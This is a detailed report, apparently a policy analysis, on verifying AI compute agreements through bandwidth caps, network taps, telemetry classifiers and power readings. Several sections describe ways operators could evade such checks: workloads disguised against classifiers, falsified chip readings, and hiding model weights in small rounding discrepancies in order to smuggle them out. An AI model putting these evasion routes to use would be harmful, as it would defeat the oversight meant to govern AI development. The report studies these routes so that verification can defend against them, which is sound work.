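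Network equipment could enforce the limit instead. Links between racks now run at 100 to 800 Gb/s, and 1.6 Tb/s links are arriving during 2026, according to *Network Traffic Hashing* by Amodo Design, an engineering company that works on AI verification. A 1 MB/s cap would limit an 800 Gb/s link to a hundred-thousandth of its capacity. In 2026, Amodo Design built a prototype limiter using data processing units, which are network cards with their own programmable processors. It limits the traffic of each tray, a drawer of chips in a rack. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think the prototype's success makes interconnect limits more viable, but they give it only one sentence and report no measurements from it. These cards handle ordinary network traffic but not NVLink, so they could limit what a tray sends over the network without slowing the fast links inside the rack.

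### What a production service would add

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their cluster bears little resemblance to a commercial one. Their models fit on one or two chips, while operators may spread a single copy of a model over dozens or hundreds. Their cluster also had no rack-scale links, and they left out KV-cache traffic. They call it "a big unknown" whether any production workloads contradict the assumption.

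DeepSeek's published figures show why the monitor has to measure traffic at the boundary of the pod, not the server. In early 2025, each of the company's decode chips exchanged about 18 GB/s with the others in its group of 144, and nearly all of this traffic left the eight-chip server. A monitor on one server would have recorded about 140 GB/s from answering requests alone, around 50 times the training traffic in the two-server test.

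AI companies use a significant share of their chips for experiments rather than production training or serving, and AI chips have other uses, such as weather simulation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test what traffic these uses produce. An agreement would need a rule for them, because a company may have a legitimate reason to exceed a limit designed for inference.

### Why serving outgrew the 2024 cap

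The estimate of 1.4 MB/s is for 72 chips serving DeepSeek-R1. Sarbakysh and Moskvin took a rate of 10,000 tokens per second per chip from SemiAnalysis' benchmarks, which they treat as near the upper end, and allowed 2 bytes per token:

72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 1.44 MB/s.

This exceeds the 2024 cap elevenfold mainly because throughput per chip is higher. The 2024 calculation used Llama 3.1 405B, which read prompts at about 310 tokens per second per H100, so the new rate is 32 times as high. Most of the difference comes from the model. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion, so R1 needs about an eleventh of the arithmetic. Newer chips and lower-precision arithmetic could account for the remaining factor of three. Memory bandwidth, which usually limits how fast chips write answers, also grows two- to threefold with each generation of chips, according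 to SemiAnalysis.

Other estimates vary widely, depending on what they measure.

| Estimate | Chips | Traffic | Compared with the 2024 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's average in 2025, text | About 100 H100 equivalents | 20 KB/s | 0.16 times |
| Scher and Thiergart, Llama 3.1 405B reading prompts | 128 H100s | 85 KB/s | 0.7 times |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin, DeepSeek-R1 | 72 | 1.4 MB/s | 11 times |
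| Lucid Computing, text prompts | 72 GB200 chips | 1.8 MB/s | 14 times |
| Lucid Computing, prompts with many images | 72 GB200 chips | 30–60 MB/s | 240–480 times |

The first row comes from *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, which divides the 480 trillion tokens Google processed in a month by the computing power the company owned. The result is about 6,000 tokens per second for each rack. The post's figure of 12 billion is an error. The average includes chips that were training models or sitting idle, so a rack that only serves customers would need a much higher rate, and a cap has to allow for that.

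Lucid Computing calculated how many prompt tokens a rack could process at half its peak speed, assuming a hypothetical model with 6 trillion parameters that uses 400 billion of them per token. The company based its proposed cap of 125 MB/s on these estimates, and the cap is at least twice the heaviest image traffic it considered. The estimates come from an AI-generated appendix, and the company has not yet built or tested the design.

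Higher throughput makes an old cap too strict, but it doesn't necessarily close the gap between training and serving, because faster chips also finish training steps sooner and so send gradients more often. If each parameter and each token takes 2 bytes, and each pod holds one copy of the model, then

training traffic / serving traffic = (parameters / tokens per pod in each step) × (training speed / serving speed),

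with both speeds in tokens per second for one pod. In the Llama example, each pod handled 131,072 tokens per step, so the first factor is 3.1 million. Pods trained at about half the speed at which they read prompts, which gives a ratio of 1.6 million, close to the figure from 2024. If a new chip doubles both speeds, the ratio stays the same.

The lower ratio for DeepSeek-R1, roughly 100,000, partly reflects the assumption that a training step takes ten seconds. A pod of 72 modern chips can process perhaps 2 million tokens or more in that time, and the more tokens it processes between exchanges, the less gradient traffic it generates per token. A developer with a larger cluster would divide each batch among more pods, so each pod would process fewer tokens per step, the steps would be shorter and the ratio would rise again. The gap for ordinary training is therefore still very wide, and it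 depends more on how developers organise training than on how fast the chips are.

### Training that communicates less

The comparison changes if copies of the model exchange updates only occasionally, as in DiLoCo. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained the same 8-billion-parameter model this way, total traffic between the servers fell about a hundredfold, from more than 10 TB to roughly 100 GB, and came in short bursts instead of a steady stream.

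The alarm still detected this run, because each burst reached at least 150 times the limit. In the serving tests, only the initial loading of a model looked similar. If enforced as a hard cap, the limit would also have slowed this run considerably, though far less than it slows ordinary training. Sending 100 GB at 1 MB/s takes 28 hours, while the ordinary run took about an hour on an unrestricted network.

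The result covers one basic version of one method, on two servers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say they do not know whether a dangerous training run is possible with substantially less traffic. They also note that some training methods exchange less data because they change only a small fraction of a model's weights. They did not test any of these methods.

Researchers have commercial reasons to keep reducing this traffic, such as making training resilient to hardware faults, the goal of *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes from a simulation that large models could be trained over internet-speed links, but much less efficiently. The simulation extrapolates far beyond any published run. It also concerns chips with ordinary internet connections. An interconnect limit can allow much less bandwidth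 than those connections, so it may still work where an exemption for slow-linked chips would not.

### Reinforcement learning

The 100,000-fold gap applies to pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text and all its weights change at every step. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug or solving a math problem, and a program or another model scores the attempt. Developers adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats.

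In reinforcement learning, only the step that adjusts the model involves gradients. The model's attempts at tasks are ordinary inference, and an attempt at a hard task can run to many thousands of tokens. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that generating and scoring attempts makes up a large fraction of the work, and concludes that reinforcement learning needs little communication relative to its computation.

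If every pod in a cluster does both jobs and spends 90% of its time generating attempts, its average gradient traffic falls to a tenth of what pretraining would need. If pretraining needs 100,000 times as much traffic as serving, this training still needs about 10,000 times as much, a difference that is easy to detect.

The contrast between training and serving traffic is much weaker when developers use different chips to generate attempts and to train on them, as they often do for efficiency. If 90 pods out of 100 generate attempts, those 90 never exchange gradients. A meter at the boundary would correctly classify them as running inference, even though they do most of the computing that improves the new model.

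Slow loading of new weights could still hinder this arrangement. At 1 MB/s, sending DeepSeek-R1's 671 GB takes nearly eight days, so the generating pods would be using an outdated model. It is uncertain how much this would hold back reinforcement learning, since developers can tolerate some delay.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin list reinforcement learning among the main weaknesses of interconnect limits and recommend studying whether it could produce significant gains under a limit. Until someone does, the measured gap is evidence that a limit can hinder pretraining new models, but much weaker evidence that it can stop developers from improving existing ones.

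### Measuring the chip instead of the network

An inspector could also try to recognise training from the chips' behaviour. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, sampled once a second. The readings include power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. Only two concern traffic, and both measure data moving between a chip and its host computer.

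The dataset contains 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop GPU to Nvidia's B200. The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the samples without training as training, so an inspector watching thousands of chips would have to combine many samples before accusing anyone.

Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they disguised training workloads and retrained the classifier. It detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips, even when it had not been trained on that type of disguise. It did worst on single chips, against disguises designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. When it had not been trained on these disguises, it detected between 43% and 87% of the workloads that used them.

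They attribute the classifier's success partly to the extra arithmetic of training, which makes it use about three times as much energy per token. But the classifier has no count of the tokens a chip has processed. A chip that reads three times as many prompt tokens could use as much energy as one that trains, so energy use can conclusively identify training only if the inspector also has a reliable token count. The classifier must also depend on other patterns, such as how power and memory use change together over time.

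This approach doesn't require inference traffic to be light, so heavy traffic between the chips running one copy of a modern model doesn't rule it out in principle. But Rahman and Tajdari only tested servers with at most eight chips. Their inference runs included DeepSeek-V3 and R1, but not a service that spreads such a model over a whole rack. Reinforcement learning is also still a problem. A chip that generates attempts performs no backward pass, so the classifier will probably label it as inference even though the work is part of training.

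The results also depend on the assumption that nobody can falsify the readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) identifies falsification as the main vulnerability, because the operator controls the software that reads the counters. The study instead used a physical probe to record 1,610 traces, 680 of them from workloads designed to mislead an inspector. The traces cover 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work.

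*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) takes a similar approach, measuring the electric current that a chip draws. Most earlier tests used recordings of a minute or less, each with a single workload. The researchers made continuous recordings, 23.4 hours in total, because a real inspector may watch a chip for hours while its work changes. Some runs combined training and inference on the same chip. All the AI runs used one transformer design with 168 million parameters, about a four-thousandth the size of DeepSeek-R1, so it is still unknown whether the method works on chips that share a large sparse model.

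## Where do newer verification designs place the boundary, and what do they check there?

A bandwidth cap limits how much data crosses a boundary, regardless of what the data contains. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 would instead use network taps to copy or fingerprint the data entering and leaving a group of chips. Inspectors could later check whether the operator's declared work explains the recorded traffic.

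*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists taps as one of six largely independent layers of verification. The others are security features inside chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. Inspectors have to establish that the declarations of work are accurate and that the chips did no large undeclared work.

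### From one chip to a whole building

As with pods under a cap, a larger boundary keeps more of the serving traffic inside but also allows more hidden training. The times below are for 10²⁴ operations, the 2025 draft treaty's limit for a training run, at the same chip speeds as before.

| Boundary | What crosses it during serving | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations inside |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Expert traffic, KV caches, text | 79 years |
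| Server of 8 H100s | Expert traffic between servers, KV caches, text | 10 years |
| Rack of 72 GB200 chips | Text, plus KV caches if prefill or storage is elsewhere | 5 months |
| Pod of 300 H100s | Text, images and files, if the pod holds both stages and their storage | 3 months |
| Cluster of 16,384 H100s | Text, images and files | 2 days |
| Building with 100,000 H100s | Text, images and files | 7 hours |

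Baker and colleagues consider taps on individual chips very difficult. Such taps would have to handle terabytes per second, either on NVLink, which is proprietary, or on memory connections inside the chip's package, so manufacturers would need to redesign the hardware. Between servers, the rates are closer to 100 GB/s and the equipment is easier to modify. Even there, a tap that stored everything would fill a 1 TB disk in ten seconds, so it would have to keep only a random sample.

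Scher and Thiergart also considered classifying a server's work from the traffic among its chips. They doubted this would distinguish training from inference, because both benefit from splitting a model across nearby chips.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from MIRI, proposes pods of a few hundred chips for inference. Mixture-of-experts traffic and KV caches would stay inside each pod, and the tap would sit on the ordinary network link that carries requests, answers and files. For training, inspectors would have to draw the boundary around the whole cluster, or tap the much faster networks inside it and sample their traffic.

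The largest boundary comes from an Oxford paper. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would place taps where a data center connects to the outside world. They estimate the outgoing traffic of 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second. A chatbot service often sends each token in its own wrapper of about 200 bytes, so the total is

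100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 GB/s.

That is a hundred times what the token identifiers alone would need. A cap that allowed 40 GB/s would also let DeepSeek-V3's 1.34 TB gradient leave the building every 34 seconds, and 100,000 chips could train a large model without sending any gradients out. At this scale, inspectors can learn almost nothing about training from the rate of traffic, so Cankaya and colleagues check the traffic's content.

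Newer designs build on the "digital perimeters" that Harack, Trager and colleagues describe in a 2025 report, *Verification for International AI Governance*. At such a perimeter, hardware gives inspectors fingerprints of a cluster's traffic that the operator cannot later change. One scheme in the report combines simple verification hardware in data centers with a separate data center that both sides have checked, where confidential computations can run. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers can spread training over distant sites with minimal loss of efficiency, so their proposals have to cover small data centers as well as large ones.

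### How a tap checks a request

Cankaya's draft follows a single request through the system:

1. The request enters a pod and the answer leaves by the same link. The tap computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each group of data packets without interpreting them.
2. The tap sends the inspector only the hashes. A glass splitter in the fiber gives the operator an identical copy, and the operator recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap is leaking nothing else.
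3. The operator keeps the original data, or whatever it needs to reproduce it. It also writes a manifest that declares what each series of hashes represents, such as an answer to a customer or a file download.
4. Later, the inspector chooses some hashes at random. The operator feeds the matching data into a sealed facility inside its own data center, together with the model and settings it says it used.
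5. Computers in the facility check that the data produces the recorded hashes. They then rerun the declared computation and compare the result with the recorded answer.
6. The computers check whether the work broke a rule, for example by training a model or running one that nobody had approved.
7. If the computers agree, the facility releases a short verdict and keeps everything else inside.

An operator that cannot produce data matching a hash has failed the check. If the rerun gives a different answer, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, so the two sides have to investigate. Cankaya leaves the procedure for these disputes open, though an agreement would need one from the start. Too many false alarms could destroy the agreement, and a cheater could blame real violations on faulty equipment.

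The inspector needs surprisingly few reruns. If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspector checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

After 300 checks without a problem, the inspector can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the records are false. After 3,000, the limit falls to 0.1%. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the data center, but 0.1% of the records covers more work in a larger one. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, it could equal the full-time work of 200 chips.

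### Why heavy traffic matters less

Suppose an operator runs prefill and decode in separate pods, and 60 GB/s of KV caches passes between them. A rate cap cannot distinguish these caches from gradients, but inspectors with a tap can, because the prompt and the model's weights fully determine a cache. The facility can rerun prefill on the declared prompt and compare the results. If the operator had labelled part of a gradient as a cache, the results would not match.

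The tap has to hash all the traffic, although more traffic does not require more checks. Cankaya and colleagues cite a circuit that hashes about 34 Gb/s. Twelve copies take up 13% of a programmable chip that costs around $4,000, and 15 copies could handle the 60 GB/s (480 Gb/s).

Storing the data is harder. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a year of outgoing text from 100,000 chips would fill 1,260 petabytes. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data center. A year of caches at 60 GB/s, the rate for a pod of only 128 chips, would fill about 1,900 petabytes and cost €34 million to store. The chips in that pod would cost about $4 million at the $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues use.

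The operator could store the caches for one day, for about €93,000, or regenerate them from stored prompts when an inspector asks. Regeneration works only if it reproduces every bit, because changing one bit changes the whole hash. Keeping both stages of serving inside one pod, as Cankaya proposes, is therefore still much cheaper.

### Checking which chips are connected

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* would have inspectors verify which chips in a cluster have fast links to one another. This would prevent a developer from reporting a training run while leaving out half of the chips that took part. The check doesn't depend on how much bandwidth inference needs.

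The report also considers ways to enforce limits, and these again rely on the old assumption. One option is the Fixed Set, and the other is a cap on how many chips can connect or on the total bandwidth between them, which a regulator could raise for approved work. Chips could encrypt everything they send to one another, so that only chips with the right keys could join a cluster. According to the report, such limits should still allow "smaller-scale training and inference", but that expectation depends on the size claim and the external claim.

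A buyer who compromised a few chips could get around these limits by using those chips to pass averaged gradients between clusters that are supposed to be separate. Taps partly avoid this weakness. Repairs also complicate a Fixed Set, which has to accept replacements for broken chips without accepting extra ones.

The next table compares how far each design still depends on light traffic at the boundary.

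| Design | Traffic it allows for | Does it need little data to leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues, taps | About 100 GB/s between servers, terabytes per second between chips | No |
| Harack and colleagues | Training spread across distant sites | No, it does not rely on training needing fast links |
| Cankaya and colleagues | 40 GB/s from 100,000 chips | No, but storage costs grow with traffic |
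| Cankaya | Mostly text and files, with caches kept inside | Only to keep costs down |
| *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms*, cluster limits | Slow links outside a Fixed Set, or an adjustable cap | Yes |

Baker and colleagues use the assumption in one place, when discussing an agreement that restricts only AI development. They suggest that some chips could be locked into fixed sets "impractical for training" so that inspectors could concentrate on the rest.

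Cankaya's cost estimate assumes that total traffic on the tapped link is at most a hundred times the traffic from requests and answers, but Cankaya lists the actual composition of this traffic as an open question. If the total is higher, the taps will cost more. A bandwidth cap based on a wrong traffic estimate, by contrast, would either block legitimate serving or let training through.

### Work that never crosses the boundary

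A tap records nothing about a training run that stays inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this, and aim to stop the results from leaving rather than prevent the run. If an operator secretly answered customers with an undeclared model, rerunning the declared one would expose the difference. But the operator could instead use the hidden model inside the building, perhaps for research, and send out only a few short conclusions.

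Inspectors therefore need to know whether the declared work accounts for the time the chips were running. Baker and colleagues suggest calculating how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken and comparing the result with the hours available. This is hard because AI chips can run at anywhere from under 1% to around 90% of their peak arithmetic speed. Decode typically uses only about a tenth of that peak, so a chip that is only serving customers, as declared, still has a lot of idle arithmetic capacity. Cankaya would also account for memory capacity and bandwidth, which decode uses heavily. Filling a pod's working memory with random data, then testing whether the data is still there, could show that nothing else was stored in it, though each test would take tens of minutes.

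Power readings offer another way to check what happens inside a building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the power draw of a whole facility. Training repeats the same step at a regular pace, for example 0.9 times per second, so the facility's power spectrum has a peak at that frequency. Ordinary inference doesn't produce this peak. However, the peak disappears if the building's power equipment smooths out fluctuations near the same frequency.

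Readings from individual chips can also mislead. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* applied the method from *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels* to its own recordings. The version designed to resist deception caught all three runs that combined training with inference on one chip, but it also labelled every sample of declared prefill as training. Differences in measuring equipment may explain part of this failure, but prefill is a natural source of false alarms because it resembles the forward pass of training.

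### Results that do not reproduce exactly

Rerunning a computation on the same inputs can give a slightly different result. Chips round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and a small difference can change which token the model picks. In some sparse models, the experts that process a request also depend on the other requests in the batch. Baker and colleagues suggest recording the random settings, rerunning whole batches and using integer arithmetic, where the order of addition doesn't change the result.

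If inspectors tolerate small discrepancies instead, an operator can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could escape this way. For 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens per second each, that is

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

or 5 MB/s, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in under three days. They regard this as by far the largest remaining leak through the tapped links. It is still small next to what the 2024 cap would have allowed. It comes to about 3 KB/s for every 128 chips, a fortieth of the cap's 125 KB/s. Pods would therefore find it even harder to exchange gradients secretly, although a finished model could still get out.

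Exact reproduction may be achievable. Cankaya and colleagues point out that DeepSeek has published software that makes inference with its V4 model reproducible, supposedly with little loss of speed. Cankaya has also written a program that imitates a chip's rounding on other hardware, and demonstrated it on a model with 4 billion parameters. One expert told Baker and colleagues that emulating AI chips multiplies the computing required by about 10,000. At that rate, an inspector who reran one request in a million would need about 1% of the original computing.

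### Sensitive data and trusted machines

A tap can be set up so that the inspector doesn't see the data, but the operator must still store it, including customers' prompts. Some AI companies promise certain customers not to keep their prompts at all. Baker and colleagues suggest deleting the data after a few days, letting large customers keep their own records, and exempting small ones. If the traffic is encrypted, the operator must also make the keys available inside the facility.

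Even a hash can reveal the text it covers if that text is too short. A typical vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, so an inspector could hash every possible one-token message and see which hash matches. Cankaya and colleagues would prevent this by putting at least ten tokens in each message or by hashing many packets together.

The sealed facility needs computers that handle a rival's model weights and customer data. Cankaya doubts that two hostile governments could ever both trust the same advanced chip, because researchers have shown that a manufacturer can make a malicious change that is almost undetectable. At least three groups of computers from separate supply chains would therefore do the same work, and nothing would leave the facility unless their results matched. The facility might occupy only three racks, but each side would have to guard it closely, because even a few leaked bits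 could matter.

Cryptographic proofs might eventually replace the facility. A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator show that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the data. One system took 803 seconds on a single A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce enough of these proofs each day to show that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. But the proofs work with integers, and nobody has yet made them reproduce a chip's exact rounding efficiently.

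### What nobody has built

Many of the device's parts exist, but the complete device does not. Stock exchanges use network taps to record trading, and researchers have built equipment that removes hidden messages from packet headers at 100 Gb/s. Cankaya and colleagues tested their design in a software simulation that ran at 39 Mb/s. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would depend on guards and shielding to stop the operator from sending data by radio or through the power lines.

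Taps inside a training cluster are further from being ready. Baker and colleagues say that proving from the traffic between chips that a cluster ran only the declared program is "an unsolved problem". Precise monitoring might also require a tap or sensor for every chip, which would mean manufacturing and installing millions of them. Cankaya's targets are a system that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and can be installed in weeks or months. Harack and colleagues expect that verifying compliance with rules for data centers will take a few years of serious effort.

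### The case for a simple cap

A bandwidth cap avoids most of these problems. Nobody has to store prompts, reproduce a calculation or build a facility that rivals can share, and the inspector learns only how much data passed. Engineers could also install a voluntary meter like the July 2026 prototype in a few weeks.

A cap can also slow a forbidden training run while it is happening, whereas a tap only produces evidence for later, which deters an operator that fears getting caught. Cankaya's design assumes both sides want to keep any cheating secret. A government that decided to abandon the agreement would not care about failing an inspection, though it could also remove a cap.

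Cankaya argues that broad totals, such as the share of computing that goes into training, are not enough to enforce detailed rules about which models companies run and what they use them for. A cap can't enforce such rules either. But enforcing an agreement that only restricts large pretraining runs may not require knowing what customers ask a model, and a cap would protect their privacy better.

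Governments could also use both bandwidth caps and monitoring. A pod capped at 1 MB/s can send out at most 32 TB in a year, which fits on two ordinary disks. Its operator could therefore keep everything the pod sent, and an inspector who became suspicious could ask for reruns later. Operators that need to move caches or large numbers of images between pods could accept full monitoring in exchange for faster links.
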